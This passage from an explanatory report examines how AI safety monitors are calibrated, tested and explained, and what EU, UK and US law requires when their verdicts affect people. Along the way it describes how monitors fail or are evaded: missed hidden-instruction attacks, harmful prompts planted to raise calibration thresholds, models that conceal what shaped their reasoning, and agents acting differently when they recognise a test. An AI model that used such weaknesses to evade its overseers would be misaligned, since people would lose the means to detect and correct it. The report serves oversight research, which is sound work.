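An ordinary calibration test can also miss them, because it measures the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. One detector had a gap of 0.06 over all cases and 0.91 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 cases were attacks, so even giving every attack a probability of zero would have added at most 60/838, or 0.07, to the overall gap. In real traffic, where attacks are rarer, they would add almost nothing. The cost rule would then fail without warning, because an attack scored at 0.1% is below even the 0.5% threshold for blocking a command.

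Biswas tried the hidden instructions on two small open models with no other defence, and about four in ten worked. Those the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Some methods set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. In the conformal approach, the operator collects the monitor's scores on *n* harmless cases and flags any new case that scores above the *k*th highest of them. Then, for a new harmless case:

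Pr(false alarm) ≤ *k*/(*n* + 1)

With 999 harmless cases and *k* = 10, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The proof assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. Because the proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works, the method is attractive for unexplained verdicts. Risk control extends the idea to other losses, such as the average harm from a monitor's mistakes.

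The conformal limit holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so a particular threshold can exceed it. An operator can get a stricter limit by flagging only cases that score above the highest of 299 independent harmless ones. There is then at least a 95% chance that the threshold's true false positive rate is 1% or less, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

Distribution shift breaks the assumption behind both versions. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before an update may not be exchangeable with scores from after it. New scores from the updated model could restore the guarantee, provided the harmless prompts come from the people who use the service.

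Even a valid guarantee limits only the average false-alarm rate over all harmless cases. If security researchers account for 5% of those cases and receive all the false alarms, an overall rate of 1% means a rate of 20% for them. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many attacks the monitor misses. A guarantee on misses would require a set of harmful cases exchangeable with future attacks, and attackers can make future attacks differ from that set by trying something new.

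### Keeping the measurement valid

An operator who lets a monitor act alone should do five things for as long as it runs:

1. Recalibrate the threshold regularly on recent cases that staff have confirmed to be harmless.
2. Repeat the whole test whenever anyone changes the monitored model, the monitor or its instructions.
3. Insert harmful test cases with known answers into the live stream, isolated from anything they could damage.
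4. Have people read a random sample of the cases that the monitor didn't flag.
5. Decide in advance which result will withdraw the monitor's authority to act alone.

Recalibrating a monitor can raise its false-positive rate if the sample of harmless cases includes only those the monitor allowed. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of harmless cases, and the operator resets the threshold to flag 1% of the rest. The monitor then flags about 2% of all harmless cases, and nearly 4% after two more such resets. The sample must therefore also include flagged cases that turned out to be harmless.

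Somebody also has to check the calibration sample. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) recommends rolling calibration, which keeps updating the baseline from recent traffic, for its detector of hidden malicious behaviour in models. But if harmful cases get into the calibration set, the threshold rises. Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts sits at about the tenth-highest score, so those ten pushed it above the score of every harmless prompt, and the monitor then caught less than 2% of harmful ones. Recalibrating on unchecked live traffic can do similar damage without an attacker. With one method that does this, recall fell to between 21% and 32% when harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic.

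The whole test has to be repeated after each fix, because improving a monitor's detection of one kind of input can worsen its detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one jailbreak family to those MTK stores, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama-3. On Mistral, the same fix cut average recall for the other eleven families from 47% to between 10% and 14%.

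Inserting test cases is the easiest way to notice that a monitor's recall has fallen. If a monitor normally misses 17 out of 100 cases, chance alone would rarely make it miss 34. The cases should be replaced regularly, and past incidents are a good source of new ones. OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures of its long-running model and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in production. However, inserted cases cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

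Reading unflagged cases can reveal harm that nobody anticipated, but it is a poor way to measure a rare error. If 1 unflagged action in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains 0.1 harmful actions on average:

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

About nine in ten such samples contain no harmful actions. If the monitor deteriorates and the rate doubles, about eight in ten still contain none, so a clean sample is little evidence that the monitor is still working as well as before. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action at the original rate, staff would have to read about 30,000 actions. They can find more harmful actions by concentrating on cases just below the threshold, but the attacks that Biswas studied often scored far lower, so part of the sample should stay random.

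The operator can use the cost rule to decide which test result should end the monitor's authority to act automatically. The made-up monitor's precision was about 25%, and suspending an account required at least 20%. If its false positive rate rose from 5% to more than about 6.5% and nothing else changed, its precision would fall below 20%. The operator could test the monitor on 2,000 current harmless cases each month and withdraw its power to suspend accounts if it flagged 110 or more, because the 95% interval for its false positive rate would then extend above 6.5%.

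The monitor needn't lose all its powers at once. At a false positive rate of 15%, about what Shire and Kim saw after their worst update, its precision would be about 10%. That is half of what a suspension requires but far above the 0.5% needed to refuse a command, so the monitor could still refuse commands but not suspend. Staff could keep receiving its flags while they repaired it. An operator who waits for a bad result before choosing the limit will be under pressure to explain the result away, especially if withdrawing the monitor means paying people to read its flags.

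### Monitoring in OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which covers reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

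According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall. A serious alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm. Developers should store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress.

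Pausing a run on an unexplained alert fits the earlier argument about holds, since a false alarm mainly wastes computing time and a person is already coming to review it. That person can check the alert against the tamper-proof transcripts. But "high recall" isn't yet a testable standard, because the newspaper's account gives no minimum figure and a developer could reach any figure by flagging more cases. The developer would have to state the recall, the false positive rate and the set of cases used to measure them.

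Training also makes drift more likely. OpenAI's expanded monitoring includes classifiers that read activations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model that produces those activations, so a developer would have to recheck the classifiers' thresholds during training as well as before it.

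OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if fully implemented. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also said that, both during training and before deployment, the company evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI has published monitorability results for several successive models, so outsiders can see whether a new model is harder to monitor than the last.

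Later that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on building more powerful systems, and said the first limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the common benchmarks would include perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity can help show how capable a model has become, but a developer would still need current error rates to show that its monitor works on that model.

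## What a monitor's stated reasons are worth

Error rates show how often a monitor is wrong, but not which of its verdicts are wrong. A stated reason might help a reviewer identify those verdicts, since the reviewer can compare it with the case. Its usefulness depends on three properties that people easily confuse: whether the explanation sounds right, whether it is faithful to what produced the verdict, and whether it helps someone find a mistake.

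Take the earlier example of an upload that a monitor refuses because the web address is unfamiliar. This time the address belongs to a supplier the user trusts, so the refusal is a mistake, and the only password in the file is the placeholder "changeme". The user might see any of these explanations:

| Stated reason | Sounds right | Faithful | Helps find the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The upload could expose sensitive data." | Yes | No | No |
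| "The score was 0.83 and the limit is 0.80." | No | Yes | No |
| "Line 14 contains a live password, 'changeme'." | No | No | Yes |

The warning about sensitive data could apply to almost any upload. The score is the real reason the software intervened, but it gives the user nothing to check. The claim about line 14 is false, but the user can open the file, see the placeholder and dispute the refusal.

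Similar things happen in experiments. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a model that claimed to have found a security hole in some code. It said that null characters inside a piece of text would make the program reserve too little memory. A jury of three language models unanimously accepted this claim, but it is wrong because the functions that measure the text and the ones that copy it all stop at the same null character. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, describe an honest explanation that didn't help. A model admitted relying on a misleading hint, and the monitor reading its reasoning accepted this as reasonable.

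### Changing the factor that the explanation blames

The most direct test of faithfulness has three steps:

1. Note the factor that the explanation blames, such as the password on line 14.
2. Remove that factor and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the monitor again, several times if its verdicts vary.

If the monitor still blocks the upload without the password, the password wasn't necessary for the verdict. The explanation may still be true, because a command can break two rules and either might have been enough, so the tester should also try removing both factors together.

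*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this problem in rule systems, where a program can work out every reason for a denial. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above $100,000 and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explained only that the assets were too high. This explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will turn it down again.

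The study covered 20 language models and seven rule systems, taken from software access controls and US benefit programmes. When a denial had several reasons, knowing whether an explanation cited a true one was no better than chance for predicting whether acting on the explanation could reverse the decision (AUROC 0.49). For 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete, true reason, the person could not reverse the decision by changing what the explanation cited. Asking for every rule improved all 14 open models that had room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

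The same thing could happen to an agent. Suppose a command breaks three of auto mode's rules and each refusal names only one. The agent fixes that problem, tries again and runs into the next. After three refusals in a row, auto mode pauses, although every stated reason was correct.

### Planting a hidden influence

In another test, the tester adds something that shouldn't matter, such as a note that the account belongs to a "verified partner", and finds the cases where this changes the verdict. A faithful explanation of those verdicts would mention the note.

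*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) applies a version of this to models that reason before they answer. The researchers insert a hint into the model's private reasoning that leads it to leave an expected item out of a list. They then ask why the item is missing, and a second model labels the reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. The paper concludes that the reasoning shapes the answer but that models won't say so when asked. An operator should therefore keep the reasoning that a monitor wrote before its verdict, and not rely on asking for an explanation afterwards.

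In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open language models as judges of text. The models compared pairs of summaries, both written by one language model, that said the same thing in different words. The judges first compared the summaries without labels. In other rounds, the researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, swapped those labels, or added a credible-looking badge that meant nothing.

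Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. This doesn't by itself show that the explanations were unfaithful, because a language model may reword the same reason after any edit to the prompt. The figures are also strangely high, since 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two texts on the same subject. Better evidence of unfaithfulness is that some explanations echoed labels that hadn't affected the verdict. The researchers measured this rate at about 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama, and no more than about 10% for the other three models. They report no confidence intervals.

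Tapwal and colleagues also tried a remedy that monitors could copy. The judge first writes notes with exact quotations and no verdict, then scores the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes. Under this procedure, padding one summary with redundant text moved at most 2% of verdicts towards the longer summary, compared with 4% to 11% for judges that gave a verdict straight away and 9% to 14% for judges that worked through a list of criteria without fixing their evidence first. So reasoning alone made these judges easier to sway. The locked notes also led to more ties, and a monitor that must either allow or refuse a command would need a rule for those.

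Mentioning the planted factor doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, because a monitor that listed everything in its prompt would pass every time. The tester should therefore also plant notes that don't change the verdict and count how often the explanation cites them as reasons.

### Using the explanation to predict new verdicts

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test:

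1. Give a model a case and record its answer and explanation.
2. Pick a real case that differs in one or two details, such as a patient of a different age.
3. Have a second model predict the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Compare both predictions with the actual answer.

They measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

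gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 70% accurate without explanations and 79% accurate with them, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points it could have risen. The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%.

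Explanations misled all five predicting models into the wrong answer for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model being explained. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, so a reviewer who read only the first answer would have wrongly expected it to follow that principle.

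However, when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by even less for the other families. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests some self-knowledge, but an unrelated model that could only guess at their reasoning still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

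An operator could run this test on a monitor by collecting refused commands, altering a detail in each and checking whether the rationales help predict the new verdicts. The result would be an average, so it would help in choosing between monitors but wouldn't show whether the rationale behind a particular ban was faithful.

### When faithful reasoning doesn't help the reader

Li and colleagues argue that researchers need separate evidence on whether a model's reasoning is faithful and whether a monitor can detect mistakes. Their experiments concern the monitored model's reasoning, but someone who reads a monitor's rationale has the same problem.

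In one experiment, models analysed code for security holes. The researchers removed a pattern in one model's activations that was associated with naming a vulnerability. This changed the model's conclusion in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns, which is modest evidence that the stated step influenced the answer. A jury of language models, given the correct answers, then graded the analyses. It graded 42% of that model's analyses correctly, while marking them all as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people given the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was difficult but not hopeless.

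The other experiment had the opposite result. The researchers told a model that an expert favoured a wrong answer, and a monitor correctly identified, in all 22 test cases, whether this hint had swayed the model. A rule that looked only at the final answer would have done equally well. The model's reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of cases, but seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful.

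One proposal is that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should label each step in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. A company could then say that its monitor's rationales help reviewers catch wrong refusals, and admit that it hasn't tested whether the rationales are faithful.

### What a probe can offer instead

An operator can show which passages raised a probe's score, even though the probe writes no reasons. For the linear probe described earlier, each token contributes exactly **w·x**/*n*, so a display of those contributions accounts for the whole score. It can still mislead a reader, because the activations at each word also carry information about the text before it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with two texts that differ only in whether the model's instructions gave it an honest or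 a deceptive persona, where the same words receive different scores. A reviewer who saw a harmless phrase highlighted might look for the problem there when it was in the instructions.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar display on probes that recognise relations between things. The highest-scoring tokens matched the most characteristic words only weakly. An operator should therefore check that deleting a passage lowers the score before showing that passage to a reviewer as the cause of a flag.

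Highlighted passages are perhaps more useful to developers. *Caught in the Act* (2025) uses them to check whether probes have learned to detect deception or only something that tends to accompany it. If a hundred flags depend on the same irrelevant phrase, the developer can see that the probe relies on a shortcut. Even a probe without shortcuts may not reveal why the model acted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes what a probe can read in a model's activations from what drives the model's behaviour.

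A system can also show the reviewer similar cases from the training data. For a detector such as MTK, which works from stored examples, the nearest ones are part of the real reason for the verdict, while for a linear probe they are only illustrations picked afterwards. They can still expose a mistake, such as when the closest "harmful" example is a harmless prompt with the wrong label. The evidence on whether examples help people is mixed and doesn't come from probes. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which examples improved people's decisions but displays of influential features didn't. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites fact-checking research in which neither seemed to help much.

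The newest approach uses a language model to translate the observed model's activations into text. The text reads like an explanation, so it is easy to trust too much. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, warn that existing methods can omit information or make it up. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether the descriptions represent what the observed model knows, since the translating model could be filling gaps with its own knowledge.

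Zhao and colleagues propose translating in two stages. One model reconstructs the original text from the activations, and a separate model answers questions about the reconstruction. An operator who has the original can compare it with the reconstruction. If the reconstruction mentions a password and the original doesn't, the reviewer should ignore any answer that depends on the password. This makes errors easier to find, but the translation adds little when the operator could have read the original.

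### Reasons that point to evidence

None of these methods can yet establish why a monitor reached a particular verdict, but a refusal can often be justified without knowing that. A user can't check "I judged this command to be risky", because it describes an inner process, but can check "This command deletes the branch release-2, which has 14 changes saved nowhere else". If that second statement is true and a rule forbids such deletions, the refusal is justified, even if the word "delete" is what actually triggered the monitor.

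Lumbroso suggests also recording what would have changed each important decision. In its refusal, the monitor could add that it would allow the deletion once someone had merged the 14 changes. The user could then check whether the branch had been merged, and the operator could test the monitor by running it on a merged branch. That test would expose a false condition, but it can't be run on a vague reason. Lumbroso also wants agents to report what they did not verify. A similar report from a monitor such as auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the results of the agent's commands, would warn the user where its view was incomplete.

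Cited evidence can be weak support for a verdict, because a monitor can nearly always find something that looks bad in a long enough record. Suppose a flagged account has a 25% chance of being abusive, and the monitor must cite a message that breaks a rule. If reviewers accept the cited message for 90% of abusive accounts and 30% of innocent ones, their acceptance raises the chance of abuse only to 50%. An operator can measure the 30% rate by asking the monitor for its best evidence against accounts that staff already know to be innocent, then counting how often reviewers accept it.

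Stricter standards don't necessarily solve this. When Li and colleagues required their jury to quote code for every part of a claimed vulnerability, it went from accepting too many analyses to accepting almost none.

Faithfulness still matters to the monitor's operator. If the monitor flags people because of their region and then finds a real breach in some of their records, the resulting bans may each be justified. But it will search innocent people in that region far more often than innocent people elsewhere, and it will miss the same breaches in other regions. Checking the evidence in each case won't reveal this, so the operator still needs the earlier test of whether flags depend on account details.

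### More accurate or only more trusting

Experiments give little support to the usual argument for explanations, which is that they help people reject a monitor's mistakes. In a 2021 study that Lumbroso summarises, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that this is still largely true with better language models.

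In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They didn't help people reject wrong advice, which people overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely where it was wrong, and that their overall accuracy hardly changed.

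*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared explanations with a plain probability on a reasoning task. People who saw explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

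At the rates in the experiment, explanations lead to higher accuracy than probabilities only if more than about 72% of the AI's answers are correct. Only about 25% of the hypothetical monitor's flags were correct. If its reviewers behaved like the people in the experiment, they would judge 33% of flags correctly with explanations and 47% with probabilities. The real figures could be higher, because rejecting a false alarm may be easier than solving a problem that the AI got wrong. But reviewers mostly see mistaken flags, and explanations did worst when the AI was wrong.

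People judge an AI's verdicts better when they can check something. Warren and colleagues had 208 people decide whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict and a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. All three groups relied on the AI about equally, accepting on average 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else.

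However, people who saw an explanation were less likely to read all the evidence. Of those who got only the verdict and a percentage, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Skipping documents may have been efficient when the explanation was a good summary, but it is a risk when the explanation is wrong.

Easy access to the evidence also matters. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In this experiment, the documents opened in the same window, and 64% of people read both for every claim. An operator could therefore put the cited file or message beside the monitor's verdict and show the written explanation only after the reviewer has looked at the evidence. The experiment didn't test that order, so the operator should try it on flags already known to be right or wrong, including wrong ones with convincing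 explanations.

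## What the law requires when a person is affected

Some laws give a person affected by a monitor's verdict a right to reasons, a human decision or an appeal, and a few also require proof that the system works. Most of these duties depend on what the verdict does to a person. Suspending someone's account can trigger several of them. If a monitor blocks an agent's command and the agent takes another route, usually none apply, because nobody has lost a contract, a job or an account.

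### Which verdicts count as decisions about a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, restricts decisions made by software alone that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A refused command is far less serious than that, and a pause that wastes a night's work probably is too. Account suspensions vary in seriousness, and a freelancer who depends on an account would have a much stronger claim than a hobbyist.

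A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm". In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't satisfied that their involvement was more than symbolic, so it applied Article 22.

Splitting the work between two companies doesn't necessarily avoid the legal requirements either. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"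 on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The same gap can arise with monitors. If a company buys verdicts from the supplier of a guard model and bans nearly everyone the supplier flags, the supplier's score could count as the decision. The supplier might then owe the explanation itself if it decides how to use people's data rather than just following the company's instructions. By the same reasoning, a ban that an employee approves because the score is high might still count as automated, but *SCHUFA* doesn't settle that point because it involved two separate companies.

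### The reasons a person can demand

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that means in a case that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither explained the logic nor given adequate reasons for being unable to. When the customer tried to enforce that decision, the enforcing court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

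On 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Supplying the algorithm alone isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

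An operator that suspends a user because of a linear probe's verdict could send the user the probe's whole formula, with its thousands of weights. The user still wouldn't know whether a question about malware or a joke about a bank robbery had triggered the suspension.

The operator could probably comply in another way. Suppose the probe gave an account a score of 0.91 and the threshold was 0.80. The operator could tell the user that it had read the messages from 3 to 9 May, that a classifier had compared the model's internal response to them with its response to known malicious requests, and that the score would have been 0.42 without three particular messages. It could find the 0.42 by leaving out those three messages and running the probe again, without knowing what the activations mean. But it must have kept the messages, the threshold and the exact versions of the model and the probe.

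Sometimes no short list of messages explains the score. If the operator has to delete half the conversation before the score drops below 0.80, the only honest explanation the operator can give may be "the conversation as a whole", and a court might not accept it.

The operator of a reasoning monitor can produce an explanation more easily but may find it harder to defend. A written rationale that had no influence on the verdict doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied", even if it sounds convincing, so the operator would need the same deletion tests. All of this is a prediction, since the case was about credit scores. But the ruling requires an accurate account of what the system did with the person's data, and it doesn't appear to require an interpretable model.

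Companies often say that they can't explain a ban because attackers would learn how to evade the monitor. Under the ruling, a company that claims information is protected as a trade secret or as other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. A monitor's exact threshold might well qualify for protection, but the company can't decide that for itself and tell the user nothing.

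The EU's Digital Services Act requires reasons even when the effect on the person is less serious. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store material that users provide. When such a service restricts content or suspends an account because the user's material was illegal or broke its terms, it must send a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts relied on, the rule or law applied, how the user can challenge the decision, and whether the service used automated means. A score doesn't contain these facts, so somebody has to find them in the record. Whether a chatbot or coding agent counts as a hosting service depends on how it works, and a company's transparency report under the Act doesn't show which of its products qualify.

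Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a significant decision about them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and managing workers, assessing credit and deciding on public benefits. Monitoring ordinary AI accounts isn't on the list, but an employer's monitor could be covered if the employer uses it to evaluate staff. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is less than the Court required of Dun & Bradstreet. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

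An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 will probably apply from December 2027, because it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which take effect at the same time as the postponed duties. Somebody could argue that it already applies, because it is in a different chapter from those duties.

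The United States has no general right to an explanation, but since the 1970s lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant can obtain the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from this duty. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, not from guidance.

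The rules on refusing credit don't apply to an AI company that bans a user. They are still a useful precedent, because lenders have kept using statistical scores under them by identifying the factors that lowered each applicant's score the most.

### When a person must make the decision

Under the GDPR, a company may let software alone make a significant decision about a person if a contract with them makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or they have explicitly consented. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing companies to use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. An operator should check whether that proposal has become law before relying on the exception.

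The EU has gone further for people who work through apps. Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work*, 2024), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects employees and self-employed people, including delivery riders, drivers and people who work entirely online, so a company that pays freelancers through an app to label training data could fall under it.

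Software may not place even a short hold on a platform worker's account while somebody investigates, because the article covers both "restrict" and "suspend" and makes no exception for short or precautionary holds. This applies even where a weak flag could justify an automatic hold if only the likely harms were weighed. The monitor can still alert someone, but a platform that wants to freeze accounts overnight needs staff on duty overnight.

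The directive also requires that the people who oversee these systems have the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. Without that protection, an employee whose manager wants fewer reversals might approve every flag. Data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

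Most governments missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to turn the directive into national law. By late November, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had written it into law and eight countries hadn't published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing the news site EUobserver, lists Lithuania as a fourth country that met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

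A suspended rider generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. In the other 23 countries, the rider would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for delays with a different directive, on whistleblowers.

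Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine's output without checking it. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every verdict. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, it applies from December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2028 for regulated products.

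Article 14 is also one of the few rules that could matter when a monitor only stops an agent. If the agent is a high-risk system, for example because it screens job applications, people must be able to oversee it. An automated monitor can help them, but a company that relied on the monitor alone would have trouble showing that people were able to intervene.

The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it, and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it.

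The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has long told organisations that a token human check doesn't count. Under its AI guidance, reviewers need the authority and competence to depart from the system's recommendation, and should weigh factors beyond its output. The regulator marked that guidance as under review after the Act passed, so operators should check for a newer version. UK courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

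In both the EU and the UK, a decision is not solely automated if a reviewer has real involvement in it. The special safeguards for solely automated decisions then no longer apply, including the EU right to an explanation of the logic. A company can therefore reduce its legal duties by adding such a reviewer, even if that reviewer catches few mistakes.

### Firing someone on a score in California

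California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the bill's author described it before it passed as the first of its kind in the country.

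The law bars employers from disciplining or dismissing an employee solely on the output of an automated decision system. That term covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, so it could include a monitor. If the employer relies "primarily" on the output, a person must corroborate it. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the reviewer can use the information behind the output or other material, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

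In an example from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software reports that an employee is chronically absent, but a reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the report as grounds for dismissal. An employer would have to make a similar check if a monitor flagged an employee's coding agent for copying customer data. Somebody would need to open the transcript, find the copying and see whether the employee had asked for it. An unexplained score can start this process, but if the transcript no longer exists and nobody can confirm what happened, the employer can't use the score to discipline the employee.

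The employee gets less information than the EU rules would provide. The employer must state in a written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. On request, the employer must also describe the employee's data that the system used. None of this explains how the system turned the data into a score.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill before it passed. An earlier version would have given workers a copy of the previous 12 months of their data, and another would have let them sue for damages. The final law covers "employees" instead of "workers" and no longer mentions deactivation, the platforms' word for closing a worker's account. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A self-employed driver whose account an app closes would get little help from it,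 although the same driver in Italy should now have a right to a human decision.

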